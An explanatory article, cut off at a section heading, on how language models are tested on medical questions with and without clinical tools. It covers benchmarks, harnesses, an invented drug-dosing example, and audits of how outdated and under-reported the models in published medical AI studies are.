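# Testing language models on medical questions with clinical tools and without them

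## What is being tested when a model answers a medical question

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Researchers measure the quality of its answers to medical questions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most published benchmarks in medicine use a bare prompt, meaning that the model receives only the question and some instructions. It cannot search the literature, open a patient's chart or run a calculator. In practice, models increasingly work inside software that lets them do all of these things. Researchers disagree about how well a score from a bare prompt predicts what such a system will do, partly because they have different ideas of what the score measures.

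### From exam questions to patient records

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced MedQA, the best-known medical benchmark. It contains 12,723 English-language questions from US medical licensing exams and practice tests, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. A typical question describes a man with three days of painful urination, gives his test results and asks for the most likely cause.

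MedQA began as a search problem. The questions came with 18 medical textbooks, split into 231,581 paragraphs, and a system was supposed to find the relevant passages before choosing an answer. Doctors who checked a sample of the questions judged that the textbooks held enough evidence to answer 88% of them. The best system at the time still scored only 36.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

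Later tests mostly kept the questions but removed the books, and models did well without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave MedQA's 1,273 test questions to fourteen models as bare prompts in September 2026. The top two each got 94.7% right, compared with 87% for human experts and a passing mark of 60%. With scores that high, the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. It also covers only a narrow part of medicine. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, accept exam questions as an early signal, but object that they measure factual recall more than usefulness and often cover a single moment in a case that a clinician would follow through many steps.

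Newer benchmarks tried to fix this. HealthBench replaced the four options with 5,000 open-ended health conversations, which graders mark against criteria written by physicians, but the model still works without tools. *MedAgentBench* (2025) moved the test into a simulated electronic health record (EHR), the hospital database of a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. It has 100 patient profiles with over 700,000 records, and 300 tasks written by clinicians. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of those tasks take one step, such as fetching a lab value or placing an order. Its own 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and need 27 tool calls on average. A tool call is a request by the model for the surrounding software to run a search, query or other program and return the result. For many of these tasks,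 a script then checks whether the right prescription or referral is in the record. None of the twelve models tested completed even half the tasks on a single attempt.

### What a harness does

The software around the model is its harness, also called a scaffold. On each turn, the harness builds the model's input from the instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever part of the history it includes. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness executes it. The harness then adds the result to its stored state and either stops or starts another turn. An agent is a model that works through several steps in this way, choosing each step based on the results of the last.

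Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness formally as a triple of procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*): a context builder, an executor and a stopping rule. Given a task *x* and a starting state *s*₀, the harness repeats three lines for as long as *T*(*s*ₜ) = 0:

```
cₜ = C(sₜ)                       build the model's input from the state
aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)                   the model produces an action
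(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)    execute it, collect the result, update the state
```

The symbol π is the model's distribution over possible responses, since the same input can produce different outputs. The result that comes back is *o*ₜ. The state includes the history, any files, the plan and the remaining time or computation. When the run ends, a scoring rule assigns the whole sequence a number between 0 and 1. A bare prompt is the smallest case of this scheme, in which *C* passes on the question, *U* records the answer and *T* stops after one turn.

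The model is involved only in the middle line, where it receives the input *c*ₜ rather than the full state *s*ₜ. A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. If the context builder drops a blood result to save space, no model can use it. If the stopping rule ends the run one step before the answer, the score is zero and doesn't show how close the model was. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model keeps no memory between steps beyond what the harness feeds back in. Its evidence comes mostly from programming, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in another. The paper limits its claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, and a harness has very little to do when the task is a single exam question.

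### One dosing question, asked two ways

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her kidneys clear the drug, so if they weaken, it builds up and she may bleed. She may have a stroke if the dose is too low. The drug's label, also invented, sets the dose at 10 mg twice a day, or 5 mg twice a day when creatinine clearance is below 35 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, from the blood.

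Suppose a doctor asks a model, without tools or access to the patient's chart, whether to change her dose now that her kidney function has worsened. The best answer the model can give is to calculate her clearance and halve the dose if it is under 35. It can give that answer from memory if the drug's label was in its training text and the manufacturer has not revised it since. But it cannot determine which dose this woman needs, so any specific dose it names is a guess. An exam writer would include her age, weight and latest creatinine in the question and offer four doses to choose from. The model could then choose the right dose without tools, but only because the exam writer had already taken the relevant information from her chart.

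Now the doctor puts the same question to the model in a harness. The context builder adds the patient's identifier and a list of three tools: a search of her record, a kidney-function calculator and a lookup of drug labels. The model first requests her creatinine results, and the harness returns two, 0.9 mg/dL from March and 1.3 from last week. A second search returns two weights, 71 kg from two years ago and 58 kg from last week. The model passes the recent figures to the calculator, which applies the standard Cockcroft–Gault formula:

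(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 (for women) ÷ (72 × creatinine) = 59 × 58 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.3) ≈ 31 mL/min

The label lookup returns a cut-off of 35. The model answers that the dose should be reduced to 5 mg twice a day, and the stopping rule ends the run.

Each step supplied something the prompt alone lacked, but also introduced a new source of error. The calculator does the arithmetic correctly, but its result will be wrong if the model enters the wrong values.

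| What goes into the calculation | Result | Dose under the label |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's creatinine and weight | 31 mL/min | 5 mg twice a day (correct) |
| March creatinine, last week's weight | 45 mL/min | 10 mg twice a day |
| Last week's creatinine, weight from two years ago | 38 mL/min | 10 mg twice a day |
| The wrong calculator: a common laboratory formula for filtration rate, which ignores weight | 41 mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface | 10 mg twice a day |

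In every row but the first, she stays on twice the dose she should have, and a doctor who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect the error. Other failures are possible too. The lookup might return an old edition of the label. The model might correctly compute 31 but apply the cut-off backwards, which *From Scores to Steps* (2025) classes as clinical misinterpretation. It might also estimate instead of using the calculator, or run out of time.

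Researchers have seen most of these failures in tests. When Wang and colleagues had agents find the inputs for clinical calculations in patient databases, the agents' score for choosing the right calculators was about twice their accuracy on the values. With one combination of model and harness, 50 of 96 runs on those tasks hit the one-hour limit. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) points out that when one agent loop both reads the notes and calls the calculator, evaluators cannot easily tell afterwards whether a wrong result came from the reading, the choice of tool or the formatting of the output.

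### What tools can supply

The record, the calculator and the label help in different ways, and the gain to expect from each is different too.

Searching the patient's record supplies facts that were never in the model's training data, such as last week's weight. The dosing task is impossible without that weight, so the tool can take a system from no usable answer to a correct one. Newer models will still need access to the record, because later training may add a guideline that an earlier model lacked, but it will not add this morning's blood test.

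Calculators compute exactly, but how much they help a model depends on why it was failing without them. MedCalc-Bench tests 55 clinical calculators on short patient descriptions, and the best bare-prompt result on one public leaderboard is 34.8%. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that this low score mostly reflects recall of formulas and decimal arithmetic, which physicians don't do from memory either. After GPT-5.2 was given search and tools on the 198 cases that a weaker model had failed in an open-book test, the paper estimated that the highest achievable score is between 94.7% and 97.4%. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), by contrast, the requests are vague and the inputs are in an interactive record database rather than a short description. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 33.92% on that test, even with calculators available, and some of the 23 models tested avoided the tools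 or invented medical knowledge. An exact calculation can also use an outdated formula. An audit in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) found that newer guidelines had replaced four of MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators, but the benchmark still counts the old formulas' output as correct.

The third case is knowledge that the model may already hold, such as the contents of a textbook. I expect tools to help least here, and less with each generation of models. MedQA was built on the assumption that a system would need 18 books, but models without tools now answer about 95% of the questions correctly. Looking something up can still fill a gap or give the doctor a source to check, but it can also do damage. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones, reports large gains for a small model, but finds that a harness has less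 to correct in stronger models and can break answers that were already right. The drug label in the dosing example belongs here until the manufacturer revises it. After that, a model trained earlier cannot know the new cut-off.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a system can do when set up well and what it does in a given test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, routinely works to close this gap. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds as the usual means. The gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. It would be a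 mistake to apply those figures to medicine, because AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents kept improving on programming and cybersecurity tasks as their computing budgets rose, whereas on HealthBench every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code.

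Contamination, by contrast, raises a model's score without any gain in ability. It occurs when test questions or answers are in the training data, which is a risk with MedQA because it has been public for years. Only the developers can inspect that data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination indirectly, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. Models also scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, although some of those may be easier, and a model can infer a question it never saw from distinctive options. Memorization probably raises exam scores somewhat, but it does not account for most correct answers, since most were to questions the models could not reconstruct. It is easier to demonstrate after further training on the question sets themselves. *Memorization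 in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models trained in this way could regenerate 14% to 21% of answer options that the researchers had removed.

Some researchers think the published literature makes current systems look worse than they are. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) describe a hypothetical 2026 clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, without tools, web search or extended reasoning. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a clinician who reads it would reasonably take this as a finding about AI in general. They do not claim that a better system would have passed, and they concede that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth."

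The opposing worry is that benchmarks overstate the models' ability. An exam question includes the relevant findings, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and lists the right answer among the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. I don't think all of that drop reflects a lack of competence, because a question that ends "which of the following is most likely associated with" the patient's disease may have several defensible answers without the options. Still, a model has no such list to choose from when the case is a real patient. Critics of the benchmarks also argue that tools introduce the failures described above, so connecting a model to a hospital's records does not by itself make it dependable.

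Both complaints can be correct, because they mostly concern different tests. On licensing questions, models without tools already score close to the maximum, so adding tools can reveal little more ability, and the danger is reading too much into a high score. The case that scores understate ability is much stronger for tasks that depend on a particular patient's data or on exact arithmetic, because a model without tools lacks something the task requires. It is still disputed how much of the failure on those tasks tools would fix, and how much comes from poor judgement, such as failing to notice that a recorded weight is two years old. Settling this requires testing the same model on the same cases with and without tools.

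## How old and how bare the systems in published studies are

Whether scores from bare prompts understate how well current systems perform depends partly on which systems researchers have tested. Four audits from 2026 reviewed the published literature. They covered how long ago developers released the tested models, how far those models fell short of the best ones available, what the papers disclosed about the setup, and whether anyone can still run the models. None of the audits repeated the experiments.

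### The lag between a model's release and a study's publication

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for work on generative language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They kept 11,628 records, including reviews and commentaries. Of these, 52 came from the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 from the second quarter of 2026. They then used a program to search each title and abstract for the names of 53 model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and to look up release dates in a table they had compiled by hand.

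They define evaluation lag as the time, in quarters of a year, between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. They could calculate it for 5,775 records, about half of the total. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. Once a developer stops updating a model family, the family keeps getting older. In early 2023, ChatGPT was only a few months old, so studies of it could not yet have a long lag. To separate this ageing from researchers' choices, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what the lag would have been if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families.

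Suppose that half of all studies in early 2023 test model A and half test model B, and that both models are one quarter old, so the mean lag is one quarter. A's developer never updates it, while B's developer releases a new version every quarter. Two years later, A is nine quarters old and B is still one quarter old. If studies still split evenly between the two, the mean lag is five quarters, a rise of four. If only one study in four still uses A, the mean lag is three quarters, a rise of two, so the shift to B has offset half of the rise.

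With the real data, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter under the frozen 2023 mix, and it actually grew by 0.329:

offset = 1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 0.56

Researchers' switch to newer models therefore offset about 56% of the ageing (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%). An offset of 100% would have kept the lag constant. If the mix of models had stayed frozen, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026.

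The exact figures depend heavily on the table of release dates, and some of its entries make the tested systems look older than they were. The program counts any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whose last listed release is from early 2023, even though OpenAI has since used the ChatGPT name for several newer models. As printed, the search pattern for GPT-4 also appears to miss the common spelling "ChatGPT-4". The 2,070 records that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT had a median lag of eight quarters. The table also lists no release after 2025, so a June 2026 study of GPT-5.5, released that April, would count as two quarters behind.

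Another rule, by contrast, makes the lag look shorter. It treats each study as having tested the newest version of its model family available at publication, so a 2025 paper on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 counts as a test of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed instead that every study had used the earliest version, the lag grew about twice as fast. The lag almost certainly widened, but the eighteen-month figure is much less certain.

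Reading papers individually avoids many of these naming problems, but the sample is much smaller. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, coded 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, 16 of them on medicine or dentistry. The newest model named in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and the middle half ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model tested was 455 to 722 days old. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety and coded them alone, after an AI-assisted search with no fixed search terms, so the figures cannot be extended to the whole field.

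### Why randomised trials look the most out of date

Randomised trials usually carry the most weight in medicine, but they had one of the longest lags between a model's release and the study's publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 84 trials, of which 58 named a model in the title or abstract. The median lag was seven quarters, or 21 months, for trials and one quarter for preprints. After adjustment for publication date, the median lag was still 4.62 quarters longer for trials than for other empirical studies. A second analysis, based on means, gave a difference of only 1.57 quarters, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

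Most of the difference came from discontinued families, which the authors define as those with no release since the start of 2024. These accounted for 62% of the trials that named a model, compared with 16% of preprints. Among the 22 trials of a family with more recent releases, the lag was almost the same as in other kinds of study. The authors conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of which models researchers choose, and much less because of how long trials take. If so, researchers could fix the problem fairly easily by choosing newer models when they register a trial or by designing it so that they can swap the model.

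This conclusion goes further than the measure allows. The lag depends only on which families a study names and when it appears. Suppose one team tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and published a trial in early 2025, while another team tested GPT-4o in January 2025 and posted a preprint that month. Both studies name the GPT-4 family, so both get a lag of three quarters, and the measure doesn't count the two years that the trial took. The method could hardly have found a difference in lag between study designs when the systems tested belonged to the same family.

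Slow research can also put a trial in the discontinued group. A team that began recruiting in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5 was using an up-to-date model. If OpenAI stopped updating it while the team was collecting data or waiting for reviewers, the finished trial counts as a study of a discontinued family. The 62% therefore probably reflects both the choice of model and the length of the research, and the audit data cannot show how much each contributed. The figure also includes any trial whose model was reported only as "ChatGPT", whichever model the participants used.

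Half of the trials that named a model gave a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, the lowest share of any empirical study design. The share was 83% for comparative evaluations, which test several models against one another.

### The distance in capability

Age is a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers often release a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one at the same time. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured the gap in capability. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, 6,108 of them in medicine. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's output.

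They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so a simple average would be unfair. Epoch instead fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each language model's ability on one scale. It fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the rating of the best model publicly available on the day of the test minus the rating of the best model tested.

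The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The rating of the best available model rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap widened by about 4 points with each year of publication.

Gringras and Salahshoor found the date of testing in only 18.4% of the full texts they could read. For the other papers, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

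Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful about which model they test, which would make those 746 papers unrepresentative. The 180-day assumption may also be wrong. If the real interval is longer, researchers had weaker models to choose from than we assumed, so their choices were better than they look. Assuming a full year reduces the median for the whole sample to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with stated dates.

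| Assumption or sample | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis: test 180 days before publication, unversioned "ChatGPT" counted as GPT-3.5 | 10.45 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Unversioned "ChatGPT" counted as GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Unversioned "ChatGPT" counted as the best model then offered in ChatGPT | 2.21 |
| Papers with unversioned "ChatGPT" left out | 7.49 |
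| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |

The second row roughly measures how far the tested model was behind the best one available when the paper came out, which is what matters to someone reading it then.

The word "ChatGPT" is ambiguous here too. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 189 papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT" but whose full texts named a particular OpenAI model. In 119, the real model was closer to the frontier than the assumed GPT-3.5, and in the other 70 the gap was the same. The most generous assumption, that researchers used the best model available, is also wrong, because many kept using older ones. Of 75 such papers with tests after the release of GPT-4o, 46 used an older model. The true median probably lies between 2.21 and 10.45.

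Every row of the table is above zero, but none could be below it, because the best available model is by definition at least as good as the one tested. A more important limit is that the index doesn't account for whether a paper gave its model tools. Epoch uses the best score a model has achieved on each benchmark in any setting, so a paper that gave GPT-5 a bare prompt gets the same rating as one that gave it search and a calculator. The 10.45-point gap therefore reflects only the researchers' choice of model, and any loss from testing it without tools would add to it. None of the index's five groups of benchmarks is medical, so a gap in points does not translate into a gap in diagnostic accuracy.

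### Cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor call the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader would assume it is about the "publication elicitation gap". They divide it into three parts. Temporal lag is the age of the model. Tier lag is the loss from testing a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a better one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, was available and had come out within 90 days of it. Configuration underspecification means the paper does not report settings that affect performance, such as whether the model could use tools.

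The reported median tier lag is 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers where a better sibling existed, but this figure is sensitive to a one-day difference in a release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54. The median also doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it includes only papers with a better sibling.

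The evidence that papers leave out the model's settings is stronger. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they produce long intermediate working before they answer, and switching it on can change the score considerably. Among papers that tested a model with such a mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. In medicine, 1.28% of full texts reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor could read only about a quarter of the papers in full, and those were not a random sample. They also cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which found that 6.3% of 159 medical papers in leading journals reported whether the model had web access.

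The papers behind these figures do not report whether the model had tools, so the figures do not prove that nearly all published tests used bare prompts. Researchers who used a model through a programming interface and mentioned no tools probably provided none, but someone who typed questions into a consumer chatbot may have had web search switched on without noticing. For a great many studies, a reader cannot tell whether a score reflects the model alone or the model with tools.

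Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran a separate search for agents, tool use and systems of several cooperating models, which gives a rough idea of how much work concerns tools. It matched 678 records, about 6% of the total. This was the fastest-growing of their fourteen areas, but only seven of the 678 studies had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. A new harness can still use an old model. One journal article in Iacono's sample described a multi-agent system for improving hospital order sets, the standard bundles of tests and treatments that doctors can order together. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, which was about 498 days old when the article appeared.

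### Multiplying the losses

If a study tests an old model in a cheap version, with reasoning off and no tools, the combined loss in performance might be very large. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, because it has more public results than most benchmarks. They start from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8% of the tasks in a strong setup, and apply nine downgrades, each of which multiplies the remaining score by a fraction. Together, the fractions multiply to about 0.12, which would reduce 80.8% to 9.9%.

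This would be a striking result if someone had measured it, but nobody ran a system with all nine downgrades. The 9.9% is only what the multiplication gives. Three of the nine fractions come from scores on the benchmark itself, and the authors estimated the other six from the nearest published comparisons. Four of the fractions also mix the named change with a change of model:

| Named downgrade | Fraction kept | Change of model in the same step |
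|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Cheaper tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The scaffold step is the largest of these. The score falls by nearly half, but both the harness and the model change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would probably have done worse in any harness, so the data can't show how much of the drop is due to the poorer harness. The tools step has a similar problem, because it compares models from two different companies in the same harness. A proper test would compare the same model with and without the tools.

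Multiplication also assumes that each downgrade removes the same share of the score whatever else has changed. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 tasks, and removing either its search tool or its planning software reduces that to 56. Each removal alone leaves 70% of the score, so multiplying predicts 39 solved tasks when both are gone. But if the planning software helped only by organizing the searches, the system still solves 56 without both. Multiplying can also predict too high a score, when one part compensates for the loss of another and the score falls sharply only without both.

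Because the example multiplies nine factors, small assumed losses produce a large total loss. If each downgrade kept 95% of the score, the product would be 63%, and at 90% each it would be 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor say that the example is an illustration and that the factors interact in practice. The 0.12 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of current ability that published studies capture, especially in medicine, since the example is about scores on a programming benchmark.

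They counted real papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, used a basic or undisclosed setup, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model to a human. In the fields where they expected a human comparison, including medicine, a less dramatic 8.9% of papers met all three conditions.

### From a dated result to a claim about AI

A test of an old model can mislead readers when its result is presented as true of all models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class (confidence interval 47% to 58%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. They corrected the 52.5% estimate for errors by the language model that classified the abstracts, using 231 papers they had coded by hand. Using only one author's labels would give 50.2%, and using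 only the other's would give 58.6%. The classification treats all general conclusions alike, so a paper that tested twenty leading models counts the same as one that tested a single old model.

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the number of days between the model's release and the study's appearance. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools and products have changed. For example, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if the researchers measured it properly, but "Large language models achieve 68%", based on the same experiment, may be false by the time the paper comes out.

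Iacono's proposed scheme ranks claims by how quickly they go out of date. Accuracy figures, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something are the most likely to be outdated by a new release. Claims about refusals, speed or cost can change when the company alters the product, even if the model stays the same. Types of error may persist after the overall score has improved. Findings about people, such as how far patients trust a chatbot or how a clinic fits it into the working day, tend to last longest, though they still depend on what the system could do at the time. A 2023 trial in which doctors ignored correct advice from GPT-4 could therefore still be informative in 2026, whereas a table of GPT-4's exam scores from the same year would mostly be of historical interest. Nobody has yet tested whether claims age in this order.

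Iacono separates the time since a model's release from "system distance", meaning changes in the search, memory, tools and other software around the model. If a hospital connected a two-year-old model to its patient records, a correct statement about what that model can do could become incorrect without any new release. None of the four audits measured system distance.

### Models that no one can run again

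Repeating a test is the direct way to check whether an old result still holds, but many studies are becoming impossible to repeat fully as developers retire the models they tested. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract model names from PubMed abstracts published since 2022. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most frequently named models in 5,242 papers, and compared the publication dates with the developers' retirement schedules as listed in July 2026.

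In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of a model already retired when the paper appeared, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that named it came out after that. About 12% of the mentions were of open-weight models, which have no retirement date because researchers can download and keep the files.

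Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers that said only "ChatGPT", because the name does not identify a model. Excluding these papers is more cautious than counting them as GPT-3.5, but it removes some of the studies that would be hardest to reproduce. The team also read only abstracts. Developers can also change their schedules.

Retiring a model does not make its results wrong, and researchers can still put the same questions to a newer model if the questions were published. But they can no longer give the old model a calculator or a patient's record and see how much its score improves, so they cannot separate the effect of tools from the effect of a better model in those studies.

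The audits also don't show which way the conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers that report failure tested weaker models than papers that report success, which would bias the literature against AI. They found no significant difference across the whole sample. Among journal articles alone, the models in negative papers were 0.9 points further behind, but among preprints those in positive papers were further behind.

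A large gap does not mean that a paper's conclusion is wrong. A model that is ten months behind may do as well as its successor on easy questions, and the successor may make the same mistake on a hard one, particularly if the mistake came from missing information about the patient. To find out whether the conclusion still holds, researchers have to run the original cases again on a current system. Of the 40 studies that Iacono examined, only three clearly included a rerun on a newer model, two of them in medicine.

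## Tests without tools, and what newer models score on them

Few researchers rerun their tests, so most of the usable evidence on how much medical scores improve with newer models comes from benchmarks that developers run on each new release. The best-known negative findings come from studies that tested one set of systems once. Two of these studies received wide press coverage in April 2026.

### Five chatbots and 21 models

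In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five consumer chatbots 50 health questions each. The journal BMJ Open published the results fourteen months later. According to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a reader without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The highly problematic answers were about one in five of all answers, or two in five of the problematic ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) mistakenly reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous.

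The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers wrote them to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, quotes "Does 5G cause cancer?", which has a clear answer, and "Which supplements are best for overall health?", which is harder to answer well because it implies that a healthy person should be taking some. The chatbots gave 40 of their 49 highly problematic answers to open-ended questions, which typically called for a list. They refused to answer only twice, and none gave a fully accurate list of references.

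Hedrih lists the systems as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The first four were two to six months old when tested. The ChatGPT 3.5 label is doubtful because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini in its free app in July 2024. The researchers write that chatbots do not look up live data by default, which suggests they tested answers from memory, but the publisher's summary does not include the search settings.

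In the audit, popular chatbots in early 2025 fairly often gave bad advice confidently when asked questions written to draw it out. The audit did not measure how often ordinary users got bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the adversarial questions may have inflated the rate they found.

The second study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* by Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), tested 21 much newer models between January and December 2025, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model reads a patient's history and findings, then answers questions in sequence about the possible conditions (the differential diagnosis), which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The researchers turned off web search and retrieval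 where models had them. They also left reasoning modes off where there was a setting, so some of the newest models ran in a weaker form than many users would choose.

Medical students compared each answer with the manual's key. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full case, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where much of the team works. But failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. The Philadelphia Inquirer shortened this to say that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time".

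That 80% depends heavily on the scoring. Questions had several correct options, and an answer failed unless it included all of them and no wrong ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time and fails the other 83%. In the study's regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnosis. The two results are compatible only if the accuracy figures gave credit for partly correct lists. The models apparently got most of the options right but seldom the complete set. Omitting one dangerous condition can still be a serious failure for a doctor, though a different one from having no idea what is wrong.

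Rao and colleagues also combined the five question types into a single score. They plot a model's accuracy on each type as a corner of a pentagon and divide the pentagon's area by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅ in order around the chart, this works out as:

score = (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) ÷ 5

The formula multiplies accuracies, so a model that gets 80% on every type scores 0.64. Scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Newer releases generally did better than older ones from the same company, but differential diagnosis remained the weak point in every generation. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67, but the reasoning models were also generally newer, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of being newer.

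The study is good evidence that 2025 models without tools were worse at listing possible answers than at naming the final one. Rao and colleagues state that their results are a baseline, and that calculators, guidelines or retrieval might improve them. They did not compare the models with doctors.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either test on later models, and the closest substitutes use different questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist cartilage injury from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, none of them from ChatGPT or Perplexity, and no answer was potentially harmful. The questions weren't designed to mislead, so the better result may be due as much to the topic as to the models. In *Comparative Evaluation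 of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were still fabricated.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

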